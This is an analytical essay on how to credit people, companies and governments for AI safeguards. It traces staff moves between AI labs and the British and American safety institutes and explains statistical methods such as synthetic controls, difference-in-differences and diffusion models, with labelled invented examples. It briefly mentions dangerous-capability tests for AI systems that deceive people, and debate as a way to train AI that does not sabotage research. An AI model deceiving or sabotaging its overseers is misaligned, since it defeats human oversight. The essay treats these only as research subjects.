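Britain set up a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 and that November turned it into the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. In the progress report *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), the institute's chair wrote that its main performance measure was its staff's combined years of experience in frontier AI, which had risen from 150 to 168 in about two months, so recruiting from companies was part of the policy.

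Jade Leung was OpenAI's governance lead until 2023, when she left to become the institute's chief technology officer (Markson, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Since August 2025 she has divided her time between the institute and the prime minister's office (UK government, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*, 2025).

She could have brought the practice of testing models for dangerous capabilities to the institute. In May 2023, while still at OpenAI, she and 20 co-authors proposed such tests in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper listed nine capabilities to look for, including cyberattacks, acquiring weapons, deceiving people and spreading without human help, and proposed that outside auditors examine models. By February 2024 the institute was testing models for several of the same capabilities.

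But her co-authors included Jack Clark of Anthropic, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and a large group from Google DeepMind. They noted that work on such tests was already under way. British officials could have read the proposal or heard the idea from any of these people. A common cause, apparently a circle of researchers who already worked across several companies, therefore explains the overlap better than one person bringing the idea into government. Hogarth praises Leung's contribution but does not attribute any particular test to her.

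Geoffrey Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the institute as a research director. Hogarth announced the appointment in February 2024, in the same report as the start of testing before release. Irving recalls in *Why I joined AISI* that he asked what he would do there if others had evaluations covered. By his account, evaluations already made up most of the technical work when he arrived in April, so his move cannot have introduced them.

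He instead spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. AI companies did not invent that idea either. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), AI researchers borrowed the term and the basic method from older safety-critical industries, and the institute's researchers built on a framework by Clymer and colleagues. Britain's Ministry of Defence had defined the term by 2007.

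There is much better evidence that Irving brought a technique called debate to the institute. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a person judges the argument, and training rewards the winner, in the hope that honest answers win. Irving proposed debate in 2018 with Christiano and Dario Amodei, when all three were at OpenAI. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which he wrote with three colleagues at the institute, describes how a company might use debate to train an AI system to do research without sabotaging it, and cites the 2018 paper as the origin of the method. Irving therefore worked on the same idea at both organisations. But Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument this way, so he brought a research idea and not a working safeguard.

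### America's institute and its directors

In April 2024 the US commerce secretary made Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes his job as designing and running tests of frontier models. He had worked on human feedback at OpenAI and co-written the 2023 proposal for dangerous-capability tests, so he could have brought either method to the institute.

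The government founded the institute five months before he joined, so he did not cause the decision to create it. He may well have shaped which tests it ran and how, but no published account traces a particular test to him. To trace one, an analyst would need the institute's test plans from before and after April 2024.

Christiano's career also shows how hard it can be to find two independent actors. Until he took the government job, he was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to make its directors more accountable and describes as independent. In September 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its committee overseeing safety and security practices across OpenAI. The foundation's announcement still describes his work at the American centre in the present tense. If the centre and OpenAI's committee both recommend a new test next year, an analyst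 should find out whether he suggested it to both before calling either a backup for the other.

Elizabeth Kelly moved from the US government to Anthropic. She was an economic adviser to President Biden, and TIME reports that she worked on his executive order on AI from the beginning. In February 2024 she became the first director of the US AI Safety Institute. Under her, according to Insurance Journal (2025), the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release. She left in February 2025 and now runs "beneficial deployments" at Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* (Concordia here is an events organisation, not the Beijing consultancy).

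Kelly could have brought Anthropic an understanding of what government testers look for, though her new job is not about testing. Hiring her can't explain Anthropic's agreement to the testing, because the company had agreed before she arrived. The prospect of a job can influence an official before she takes it, but there is no sign of that here. OpenAI made an agreement too, so Anthropic's was not special treatment.

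Within four months in 2026, three people were chosen to lead the American centre, by then renamed CAISI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, then replaced him during his onboarding with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. Fall resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the department saying that Arvind Raman, the head of CAISI's parent agency and a former engineering dean, would be acting director. An official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary.

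Burns had no time to bring Anthropic's practices to the centre, so his case is more useful as an example of policy deciding who moves. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI. The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. If Burns lost the job because of the dispute, an analyst who later finds few Anthropic practices at the centre should not attribute this only to the absence of Anthropic staff, because the administration's view of Anthropic could explain both the missing staff and the missing practices.

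None of the directors who served came from an AI company, yet the centre tested models under them, so testing doesn't require a director from a company, although staff such as Christiano may have supplied the expertise. By November the centre had changed its name again and stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It may have stopped publishing because it had no permanent director, because officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, or because its budget was only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Evidence from one agency over a few months isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

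Shared funding can also lead a company and a government to support the same policies. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) alleges that Jason Matheny, a Biden adviser, hired staff with ties to a non-profit whose funder had also invested heavily in Anthropic, and that these staff then pushed for policies Anthropic supported. If so, the government's support for those policies was not independent of Anthropic's. But people who already worry about AI may seek out the same funders, employers and policies, so the shared funding alone does not show that money changed anyone's views.

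### Evidence from inventors and lobbyists

No known study has measured how much AI safety practice spreads when staff move. Economists have measured the effects of such moves in other fields, and their methods are useful here.

Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so they record where ideas came from. In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal (2011) counted how often firms cited the earlier patents of inventors they hired, before and after each move, and compared this with citations of similar patents by other inventors. Hiring an inventor more than tripled the firm's use of that person's earlier inventions, an increase of about 219 per cent. Almost half of the increase came from the recruits building on their own work, and this share stayed high for years.

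Irving's paper on debate shows that he kept using his idea, but not that the institute would use it without him. Stronger evidence of that would be a debate project at the institute that he neither led nor wrote, or one that continued after he left.

*Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) studied engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones. Knowledge was more likely to move with them when their expertise was far from what the new firm already did and when they worked outside its core business. This fits Irving's experience, since he added most where the institute did not already have a large team. The finding also suggests that an experienced tester who joins an institute full of testers may change less than her experience would lead us to expect.

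Former officials may bring contacts as well as knowledge. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by tracking what happened to American lobbyists when a senator they had once worked for left office. The lobbyists kept their knowledge of law and procedure but lost their contact in the Senate. The revenue they generated fell by 24 per cent, immediately and for a long time, and it fell further if the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees. So their clients had been paying in large part for access.

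By the same reasoning, Kelly's contacts in the Biden White House were much less useful after January 2025, which makes it more likely that Anthropic wanted her experience. However, she also knew civil servants and foreign institutes that outlasted the administration. The lobbying result also measures money, so it doesn't show that the senators changed any law.

### Checking whether a mover mattered

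The easiest check is the order of events. If an institute ran a test before someone joined, their move did not introduce it, as with Irving and evaluations. This check is better for ruling out a move as the cause than for confirming it. Leung moved before the institute began testing, but many other things that could have led to testing also happened before then. People can also influence an institute before they join, through papers or informal advice, so the analyst should look for earlier contact as well as the starting date.

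Another check compares practices the new hire knew with similar practices they did not know, much as Singh and Agrawal used patents by other inventors for comparison. Suppose an institute hires someone from company A and nobody from company B. Within two years it adopts six of ten practices that only A had used, and three of ten comparable practices that only B had used. It would probably have adopted about three of A's practices anyway, so the new hire may account for the other three. That number could be too high if the institute recruited from A because it already preferred A's methods.

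The British institute allows a rough version of this check. From early on, it also studied AI's effects on society, which the 2023 proposal that Leung co-wrote mostly didn't cover, and it hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead that work. The institute therefore chose some subjects for reasons other than its OpenAI recruits' writings. Leung may, however, have known about subjects that the proposal didn't cover.

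The analyst can also look at companies that exchanged no staff with the government. In November 2023, nine companies agreed to let governments test their models. Leung and Irving had worked at only two of them, OpenAI and Google, so such moves were not necessary for a company to agree. A proper test would require knowing the previous employers of the whole technical team, which had 23 researchers by early 2024, and accounting for companies copying each other.

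### Credit for people and for institutions

Treating people as the actors can change the amount of credit as well as its owner. Suppose a circle of researchers has members in a company and in a government, and either organisation could bring about a safeguard. With the circle, each has a 60 per cent chance of doing so. Without it, each has a 10 per cent chance. If the two chances are otherwise independent, these invented numbers give:

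- with everyone present, P(S) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84
- without the government, P(S) = 0.60
- without the company, P(S) = 0.60
- without the circle, P(S) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

The government and the company each make a difference of 0.24, while the circle of people they share makes a difference of 0.65. Someone who looked only at the institutions would conclude that the safeguard was fairly likely to arrive without either of them, and would miss how much both relied on that circle.

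The researchers don't deserve all the credit, though. If both institutions were missing, the probability would fall from 0.84 to zero, because researchers cannot test an unreleased model without access to it. Governments can also replace people. When the Commerce Department dropped Burns, it had another director within days. How much the circle matters depends on whether the next candidates would have had the same ideas. Only a few hundred people have experience in this work, so those candidates may well have learned the ideas from the same colleagues.

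## Can other firms or countries be combined into a statistical comparison?

Japan is an imperfect comparison for South Korea, and DeepSeek for Z.ai, because any two countries or companies differ in more ways than the one an analyst wants to study. A combination of several may be a closer match. Economists call this a synthetic control and use it to estimate how an event affected one large unit, such as a state or country. No known study has used this method to measure the effect of a law, company or campaign on an AI safeguard.

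Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, sets out the method. The treated unit is the one that the event affected, and the donor pool is a set of similar units that it did not affect. Each donor gets a weight. No weight may be negative, and together they must add up to one. If the treated unit is number 1 and Yⱼₜ is the outcome for unit j at time t, the estimate of what the treated unit would have done without the event is

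Ŷ₁ₜ = Σ wⱼ Yⱼₜ

where the sum runs over the donors. This is the counterfactual baseline. The estimated effect is the gap between it and what really happened:

effect = Y₁ₜ − Ŷ₁ₜ

The weights come from the period before the event. The analyst lists characteristics that predict the outcome, usually including its earlier values, and looks for the weights that make this distance as small as possible:

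√[ Σ vₕ (Xₕ₁ − Σ wⱼ Xₕⱼ)² ]

Here Xₕ₁ is the treated unit's value for characteristic h, Xₕⱼ is donor j's value, and vₕ is the importance of that characteristic. If the mixture tracked the treated unit for years and the two diverged after the event, the analyst has some reason to attribute the difference to the event. The weights depend only on data from before the event, so an analyst can publish them before the results exist, which makes it harder to choose donors that give the answer the analyst wants.

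### Smoking in California

In November 1988, Californians voted for Proposition 99, which raised the tax on cigarettes by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. Smoking was already falling faster in California than elsewhere, so the rest of the country was a poor comparison. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, built a synthetic California from 38 states that had no such programme. The best mixture was about 33 per cent Utah, 23 per cent Nevada, 20 per cent Montana, 16 per cent Colorado and 7 per cent Connecticut, with nothing from the other 33.

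In 1988, cigarette sales were 90 packs per person in California and 92 in synthetic California, while the average for the 38 states was 114. By 2000, California's sales were about 26 packs per person lower than synthetic California's.

### A made-up firm and its stand-in

Suppose a regulator imposes a rule on one AI firm, and an auditor scores the safeguards of that firm and three others from 0 to 100.

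| | Weight | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated firm | | 50 | 80 |
| Donor A | 0.5 | 40 | 55 |
| Donor B | 0.5 | 60 | 75 |
| Donor C | 0 | 20 | 25 |
| Synthetic firm | | 50 | 65 |

The estimated effect is 80 − 65 = 15 points. The firm improved by 30 points, so on this estimate half of the improvement would have happened anyway.

Now suppose donor B copied some of what the treated firm did to comply, and would otherwise have reached only 65. The baseline should then be 0.5 × 55 + 0.5 × 65 = 60, so the true effect is 20. In general, the analyst has to add each donor's spillover, multiplied by its weight, to the estimated effect. Here that adds 0.5 × 10 = 5.

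Another weakness of the example is that other weights fit equally well. Weights of 0 on A, 0.75 on B and 0.25 on C also produce a score of 50 beforehand, but they give a baseline of 62.5 and an effect of 17.5. When several mixtures fit equally well, Abadie favours one made of donors that each resemble the treated unit. Here those donors are A and B, which are each 10 points away from it, while C is 30 points away. A longer run of earlier scores would also rule out many of the alternatives.

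### Six requirements that AI safeguards strain

A synthetic control needs donors that did not go through the event or anything like it. For California, this meant dropping four states that had started tobacco programmes of their own and seven that had raised cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more. AI companies are harder to separate. At the Seoul summit of 2024, companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts 12 companies that had kept the promise and six that had not, including Mistral and Zhipu. The donors would have to be companies that never promised, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and neither has published a framework.

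Comparing signatories with non-signatories could overstate the summit's effect, because companies chose whether to sign, and those already inclined to publish frameworks were probably more willing. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs before the summit. A weighted combination of two Chinese firms would also be a strange stand-in for Microsoft.

The method also assumes that companies did not react to the event before its official date. Suppose the treated firm anticipates the rule and improves from 50 to 60 before it takes effect. An analyst who matches on the latest score will give donor B all the weight, get a baseline of 75 and report an effect of 5 instead of 15. Abadie suggests backdating the event to before anyone could have expected it. Going back too far does little harm in itself, because the method estimates the effect separately for each period and will show almost none in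 the early ones. But the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, so backdating to that point leaves no earlier chatbots to match.

Spillover is also a problem beyond the European rules that companies apply worldwide. An analyst can discard any donor the event may have affected, but the donors most like the treated unit are often the most exposed. In Abadie's example of German reunification, Austria made up 42 per cent of the synthetic West Germany. If reunification drew trade and investment away from Austria, the estimate understates what West Germany lost. Similarly, the natural donors for Anthropic are OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which compete with it, hire from the same pool of people and read its papers. If the analyst discards them, the remaining firms will resemble Anthropic much less.

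A mixture cannot score higher than its best donor, because the weights are never negative and sum to one. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's framework 34 per cent and OpenAI's 33, so OpenAI alone is a near match on the overall score. But on risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, Anthropic scored 49 per cent and the runner-up, the Emirati company G42, scored 38, so no mixture of the others can match Anthropic. Abadie advises against using the method when the fit is poor. An analyst can sometimes match changes in the score instead of its level, though changes tend to be noisier. The lack of a good match is a serious problem for questions of credit, because the firms people argue about are often the leaders.

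A long record before the event matters because a mixture can match a short record by luck. The California study had 19 years of earlier data and the German study had 30. Under the statistical model that Abadie uses, the possible bias shrinks as the earlier record gets longer, provided the fit is good. It grows with the number of donors, because more donors mean more chances of a lucky match. Frontier safety frameworks have hardly any earlier record. No leading company had a framework before September 2023, so every firm would score zero throughout that period and any set of weights would fit perfectly.

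The effect also has to be larger than the outcome's ordinary variation. Framework scores can move for reasons unrelated to any rule. When xAI revised its framework in August 2025, it dropped a commitment to have outsiders red-team its safeguards, and its scores on several criteria fell. A grader who reads one clause as "partially addressed" instead of "moderately addressed" lowers that criterion's score from 50 to 25. With this much variation, a rule that raised a firm's total by two points would be hard to detect.

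### Placebo tests

To judge whether a gap could be noise, the analyst pretends that each donor in turn was the treated unit, builds a synthetic control for it from the other donors, and measures the gap. These are called placebo tests because the donors did not receive the treatment. If donors show gaps as large as the real one, the real gap is weak evidence that the treatment had an effect.

Some donors are hard to match even before the event, so a large gap afterwards proves nothing about them. Abadie therefore divides the typical gap after the event by the typical gap before it. A firm that is 15 points from its synthetic version afterwards and was 1 point away before has a ratio of 15. A firm that is 15 points away afterwards and was already 10 points away has a ratio of 1.5. With J donors, the p-value is

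p = (number of units whose ratio is at least as large as the treated unit's) / (J + 1)

The count includes the treated unit, so the numerator is at least 1. With eight donors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/9, or about 0.11, however large the effect. Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.05 takes at least 19 donors. California had the largest ratio among 39 states, which gives a p-value of 1/39, or 0.026. If one of the 12 companies with a graded framework were the treated unit and the other 11 were its donors, the p-value could not go below 1/12, or 0.083.

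Even a small p-value gives the exact probability of getting such an extreme result by chance only if chance determined which unit the event affected, which it rarely does. Abadie concedes that for German reunification it is hard to say what the placebo would be, since France had no separate part to reunify with. It is no easier to say what it would mean for Cohere, a Canadian AI company, to have had Anthropic's founders.

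Other checks need no extra donors. One moves the event to an earlier, false date. When Abadie and his co-authors pretended that Germany had reunified in 1980, the synthetic version still tracked West Germany's income until about 1990, when the gap opened. Another check leaves out one donor at a time. The German result held up, but the invented AI example fails because, without donor B, the best available mixture is donor A alone, whose score of 40 before the event is 10 points away from the treated firm's.

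### What there is to measure

A synthetic control requires measuring the same thing in the same way at many firms over many years. For AI safeguards, the closest candidates are graded frameworks, transparency indexes and jailbreak success rates.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, graded 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. SaferAI also published grades in 2024, but those covered everything a company had made public, including research papers, while the newer ones cover only its safety framework. A company's score could therefore change between the two rounds even if the company did not. SaferAI intends to keep its method fixed from now on, so a usable series may be starting, but it will record companies' written promises, which they may not keep. xAI, for instance, had promised to share evaluation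 results but released its Grok 4 model without a report on them.

Graders also disagree with one another. SaferAI puts Meta at 21 per cent, just above Google DeepMind at 20. AI Lab Watch, which covers more than frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20 and Meta 5. An analyst testing whether some event had improved Meta's safeguards would treat Meta as an average firm using SaferAI's ratings and a weak one using AI Lab Watch's, and would pick different donors for each.

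The best-known transparency index, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. The first round, in October 2023, covered ten companies and relied on what researchers could find in public. In the second, in May 2024, developers submitted information themselves. The third, in 2025, revised the indicators. Three rounds, each measured differently, are too few to fit weights to. The index also measures only disclosure, which is one part of safety.

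Jailbreak success rates are more attractive because they measure behaviour, but each tester uses different attacks and requests. Even CAISI's results do not form a series, because it switched from one common jailbreak for DeepSeek to the best of 30 for GLM-5.2. For open-weight models, whose old versions remain available, researchers could build a consistent record going back several years by running the same attacks on every version from every developer. This record would leave out the filters around a company's public service, and companies often withdraw their older closed models, so the firms most often credited with safeguards would be the hardest to include.

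### Italy's ChatGPT ban

A simpler relative of synthetic control has produced results about AI, though about its use. Difference-in-differences compares how much the treated group changed with how much an untreated group changed:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (controls after − controls before)

The groups may start at different levels, but the method assumes they would have moved in parallel without the event. In the invented example, the treated firm gained 30 points and donors A and B gained 15 each, so the effect is again 15. If the analyst also includes donor C, which gained 5, the donors' average gain is 11.7 and the effect becomes 18.3. Synthetic control is a way to choose the donors by rule.

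On 31 March 2023, OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy in response to objections from the country's data protection authority. It restored service on 28 April, after addressing the concerns. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) used the four-week gap to study how ChatGPT affected programmers. It followed 88,022 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in Italy, France and Portugal, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. French and Portuguese users, who kept their access, were the controls. In the weeks before the ban, activity in Italy did not diverge significantly from that in the other two countries.

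During the ban, Italians' coding activity fell by 6.4 per cent relative to the controls. Their uptake of new programming languages fell by 8.4 per cent, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker. Coding activity fell by 15.2 per cent among newcomers to GitHub, but little or not at all among experienced users. The study also attributes a 9.6 per cent increase in reviewing and discussing other people's code to ChatGPT. That increase appeared only after the ban ended, compared with the weeks before it began. Italians had access in both periods, so the increase is hard to attribute to access.

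People who got round the ban would make its measured effect too small. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found signs of this. Using a synthetic control on daily data from European Union countries, they found that Italian use of Tor, software that hides a user's location, and other tools for evading blocks rose after the ban. Bonabi and colleagues repeated their own analysis on the first week alone, when fewer people would have found a workaround, and got similar results. They also ruled out a switch to chatbots from Google, Meta and Anthropic, which were not yet available, but not to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had launched in February.

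The earlier study found a different pattern after the same ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. Among those who listed an employer, the daily chance of releasing a finished piece of software fell by about half in the first two business days, from a base of 2.4 per cent, and then recovered. Total activity did not change measurably. Their follow-up, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), looked at the first four working days. According to Bonabi and colleagues, it found no significant overall effect on output, but less experienced users did better without ChatGPT, the opposite of the later result for newcomers. The choice of time window, controls and outcome can apparently reverse a result, even for an event as clear-cut as this ban.

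The 88,022 users also provide less evidence than their number implies, because the ban hit one country and anything else that happened in Italy that April would affect all its programmers at once. If the analyst treats countries as the units, as in a placebo test, the p-value cannot fall below 1/3 because there are only three countries.

None of these studies measured whether the ban made ChatGPT safer or more private, which the Italian authority would need to show to claim credit. Because of spillover, the same design could detect a protection only if OpenAI added it in Italy but not in comparison countries such as France.

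### Methods for a handful of cases

The sociologist Charles Ragin developed qualitative comparative analysis in the 1980s for studies with too many cases to narrate one by one and too few for ordinary statistics. The analyst records whether each condition is present in each case, then uses logic to find the combinations that always come with the outcome. Here are six invented firms, where the campaign is the actor claiming credit:

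| Firm | Campaign | Business customers | Binding rule | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 6 | No | No | Yes | No |

Firms 1 and 2 differ only in the campaign, and both have the safeguard, so the campaign is unnecessary when there are business customers and a rule. Firms 1 and 3 show in the same way that the rule is unnecessary when there are business customers and a campaign. The table reduces to business customers plus either a rule or a campaign. In Mackie's terms, the campaign is an INUS condition, like the lightning in the forest fire.

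This also gives a different verdict for each firm. Without the campaign, firm 3 would look like firm 4, which has no safeguard, so the campaign passes the but-for test for firm 3. Firm 1 would look like firm 2, which has one, so the campaign fails the test for firm 1.

The result is fragile, however. If firm 4 turns out to have had the safeguard, having business customers becomes sufficient by itself and the campaign drops out of the explanation. The table covers six of the eight possible combinations of three conditions. Each further condition doubles the number of combinations, so with a dozen AI companies, most would soon have no example. The method also assumes the firms are independent, which is false if firm 2 copied firm 1.

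Bayesian updating handles small numbers differently. The analyst states how likely each explanation seemed beforehand and how strongly each predicts the evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | actor needed) / P(evidence | would have come anyway)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it starts out equally likely that the safeguard was coming anyway and that the actor was needed. Three similar firms that the actor never approached went two years without adopting the safeguard. Each firm had a 60 per cent chance of adopting it in that time if it was coming anyway, but only a 20 per cent chance if the actor was needed. The probability that none of the three would adopt it is then 0.4³ = 0.064 if it was coming anyway and 0.8³ = 0.512 if the actor was needed. The odds that the actor was needed therefore rise from 1:1 to 8:1, which is a probability of 89 per cent.

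There is no minimum number of cases, but every input is a judgement. If the three firms follow one another, they count as one case, so the odds rise only to 0.8/0.4 = 2 and the probability is 67 per cent. A sceptic who thinks firms adopt safeguards slowly, and lowers the 60 per cent to 40, gets a probability of 70 per cent even if the three firms are independent. People who disagree can at least see which number they disagree about and look for evidence on it.

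## What can adoption dates show about who influenced whom?

Three firms that copied each other count as only one case, so an analyst needs a way to detect copying. The order in which firms adopted a safeguard can suggest copying but doesn't prove it. If one company publishes a safety policy in September and a rival publishes one in December, the rival may have copied it, both may have reacted to the same news, or the rival may have started writing in July. Political scientists have worked on this problem for decades, because American states often pass similar laws within a few years of each other.

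### Which states could still adopt

Researchers used to explain new state policies either by conditions inside each state, such as its wealth and politics, or by what neighbouring states had done. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, combined both explanations in one model and applied it to state lotteries, which began with New Hampshire's in 1964. They used event-history analysis, which was already well known to biologists and other social scientists.

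Each row of the data is one state in one year. The risk set for a year consists of the states that have not yet adopted the policy. The hazard is the chance that a state in the risk set adopts it that year.

A state leaves the data after the year it adopts a policy, because it can't adopt that policy again. Suppose 10 of 50 states start a lottery in the first year and another 10 in the second. The hazard rises from 10/50 (20 per cent) to 10/40 (25 per cent). An analyst who kept the first ten states in the data would get 20 per cent both times and miss that the remaining states had become more likely to adopt.

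A hazard has to lie between 0 and 1, so analysts usually give it a logistic form:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

P is the hazard for one state in one year, and each x is something that might affect it, such as the state's unemployment rate. Raising an x by one unit multiplies the odds of adoption by e^b, so a b of 0.7 roughly doubles them.

One of the x's can record whether a neighbouring state already has the policy. Neighbours tend to be alike, so they may adopt at about the same time without influencing each other. Berry and Berry argue that, in that case, the neighbour's estimated effect should shrink to almost nothing once the model includes the characteristics that neighbours share. But an analyst can include only characteristics that someone has measured.

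### Learning, competition, imitation and coercion

A neighbour's law can matter for several reasons. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied antismoking rules in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000 and distinguished four routes:

- **Learning.** Officials adopt a policy because it has worked elsewhere.
- **Economic competition.** Officials consider where money will go. A city may hesitate to ban smoking in restaurants if diners can drive to the next town.
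- **Imitation.** Officials copy a place they admire in order to resemble it, whatever the policy achieves. Shipan and Volden compare this to jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did.
- **Coercion.** A higher authority forces or pressures the adopter. The American federal government got states to lower their speed limits by threatening to withhold highway money.

Most of these routes make adoption more likely after a neighbour adopts, so a single variable for neighbours' adoption can't separate them. Shipan and Volden therefore measured each route separately. They measured learning by how widely other cities in the state had adopted the rule, and imitation by whether the nearest bigger city had adopted it. They measured competition by the likely economic effects across city borders, and coercion by state laws, some of which barred cities from passing stricter rules of their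 own.

They found evidence of all four. Imitation faded sooner than the others, and small cities imitated more and learned less than large ones. They concede that the categories overlap in practice, since a neighbour's smoking ban both offers a lesson and changes the competition. Gilardi (2016) warns that diffusion is a process, so states whose laws grow more alike have not necessarily influenced each other.

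### AI laws in the American states

In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) applied the method to AI. They used a list of 181 state bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. The laws had little in common beyond AI. Colorado barred insurers from using algorithms that discriminate by race or sex, while Utah set up research partnerships between universities and businesses.

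The main model was designed to predict each state's first AI law from 15 variables, including income, unemployment, education, the governor's party and the number of earlier AI bills. One variable recorded whether a bordering state had passed an AI law by the previous year, and another did the same for states with similar politics. The data contained 266 state-years.

Time had by far the clearest effect. The odds of adoption multiplied by about 19 each year (a coefficient of 2.94). Higher unemployment and inflation were associated with fewer laws, which Parinandi and colleagues attribute to legislators' fear that voters see AI as a threat to jobs. But the study used the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so anything else that happened across the country that year could explain the inflation result.

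Neither a bordering state's law nor a politically similar state's law had a statistically significant effect, but this is only weak evidence that states ignored each other. The coefficient for a bordering state was 0.86, with a standard error of 0.94. Taken at face value, this means that a neighbour's law more than doubles the odds of adoption. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.98 to 2.70, so the data are compatible with a neighbour's law cutting the odds by more than 60 per cent or multiplying them by about 15.

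The range is so wide because the model was based on few adoptions. There were fewer than 27 first laws, since states such as Illinois passed more than one, so the model had fewer than two first laws per variable. A common, though disputed, rule of thumb is to have about ten. Parinandi and colleagues also ran the analysis on proposed bills, which are more numerous. A neighbour's law again had no significant effect, but the interval still included a tripling of the odds.

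The model could also miss influence that did not depend on borders or ideology. If legislators everywhere had copied California, the copying would have appeared as part of the time trend.

Two newer studies from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, cover the busier years since then. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) applied qualitative comparative analysis to 385 bills. They found the most activity in Democratic-leaning states with young populations and in rich states with Democratic governors. Their follow-up, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (2026), found that 44 of the 114 bills on responsible governance became law, a higher share than for bills on protecting individuals or on transparency. Bills tended not to pass in states with few highly skilled workers or a weak climate for new businesses.

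Neither study tested whether states influenced each other, but the first suggests another explanation for similar laws. California, New York and Illinois fit both of its descriptions of an active state, so when they pass similar AI laws, the reason could be their similar politics and wealth.

### The spread of frontier safety frameworks

The order in which companies adopted frontier safety frameworks is fairly easy to reconstruct. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, says it introduced the idea in 2023.

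| Date | New frameworks | Total |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 3 |
| June to December 2024 | Naver, Magic | 5 |
| January to March 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (in draft), Nvidia | 12 |
| April to December 2025 | None | 12 |

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to publish a framework, assess severe risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

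METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the Seoul commitments, so the commitments can't have caused them. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, the commitments drew on the three companies' frameworks. If the commitments then led Microsoft or Amazon to publish frameworks, Anthropic deserves some of the credit, and perhaps METR does too.

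METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that all three Chinese signatories broke their promise to publish a framework.

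American states then turned the voluntary practice into law. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. New York's RAISE Act followed in December. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the Illinois legislature had passed SB 315, which adds yearly outside audits. All twelve frameworks are older than these laws, so the laws can at most have kept them in place, improved them or extended the practice to other companies.

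### A summit and a leap in the same month

An invented example shows how an analyst might look for a summit's effect. Twelve firms have no safety framework, and each has the same hazard h per month. The expected number of adoptions in six months is

12 × (1 − (1 − h)⁶)

This gives 1.4 adoptions with a hazard of 2 per cent and 7.5 with a hazard of 15 per cent. If one or two firms adopted in the six months before a summit and seven or eight in the six months after it, the hazard probably jumped around the time of the summit.

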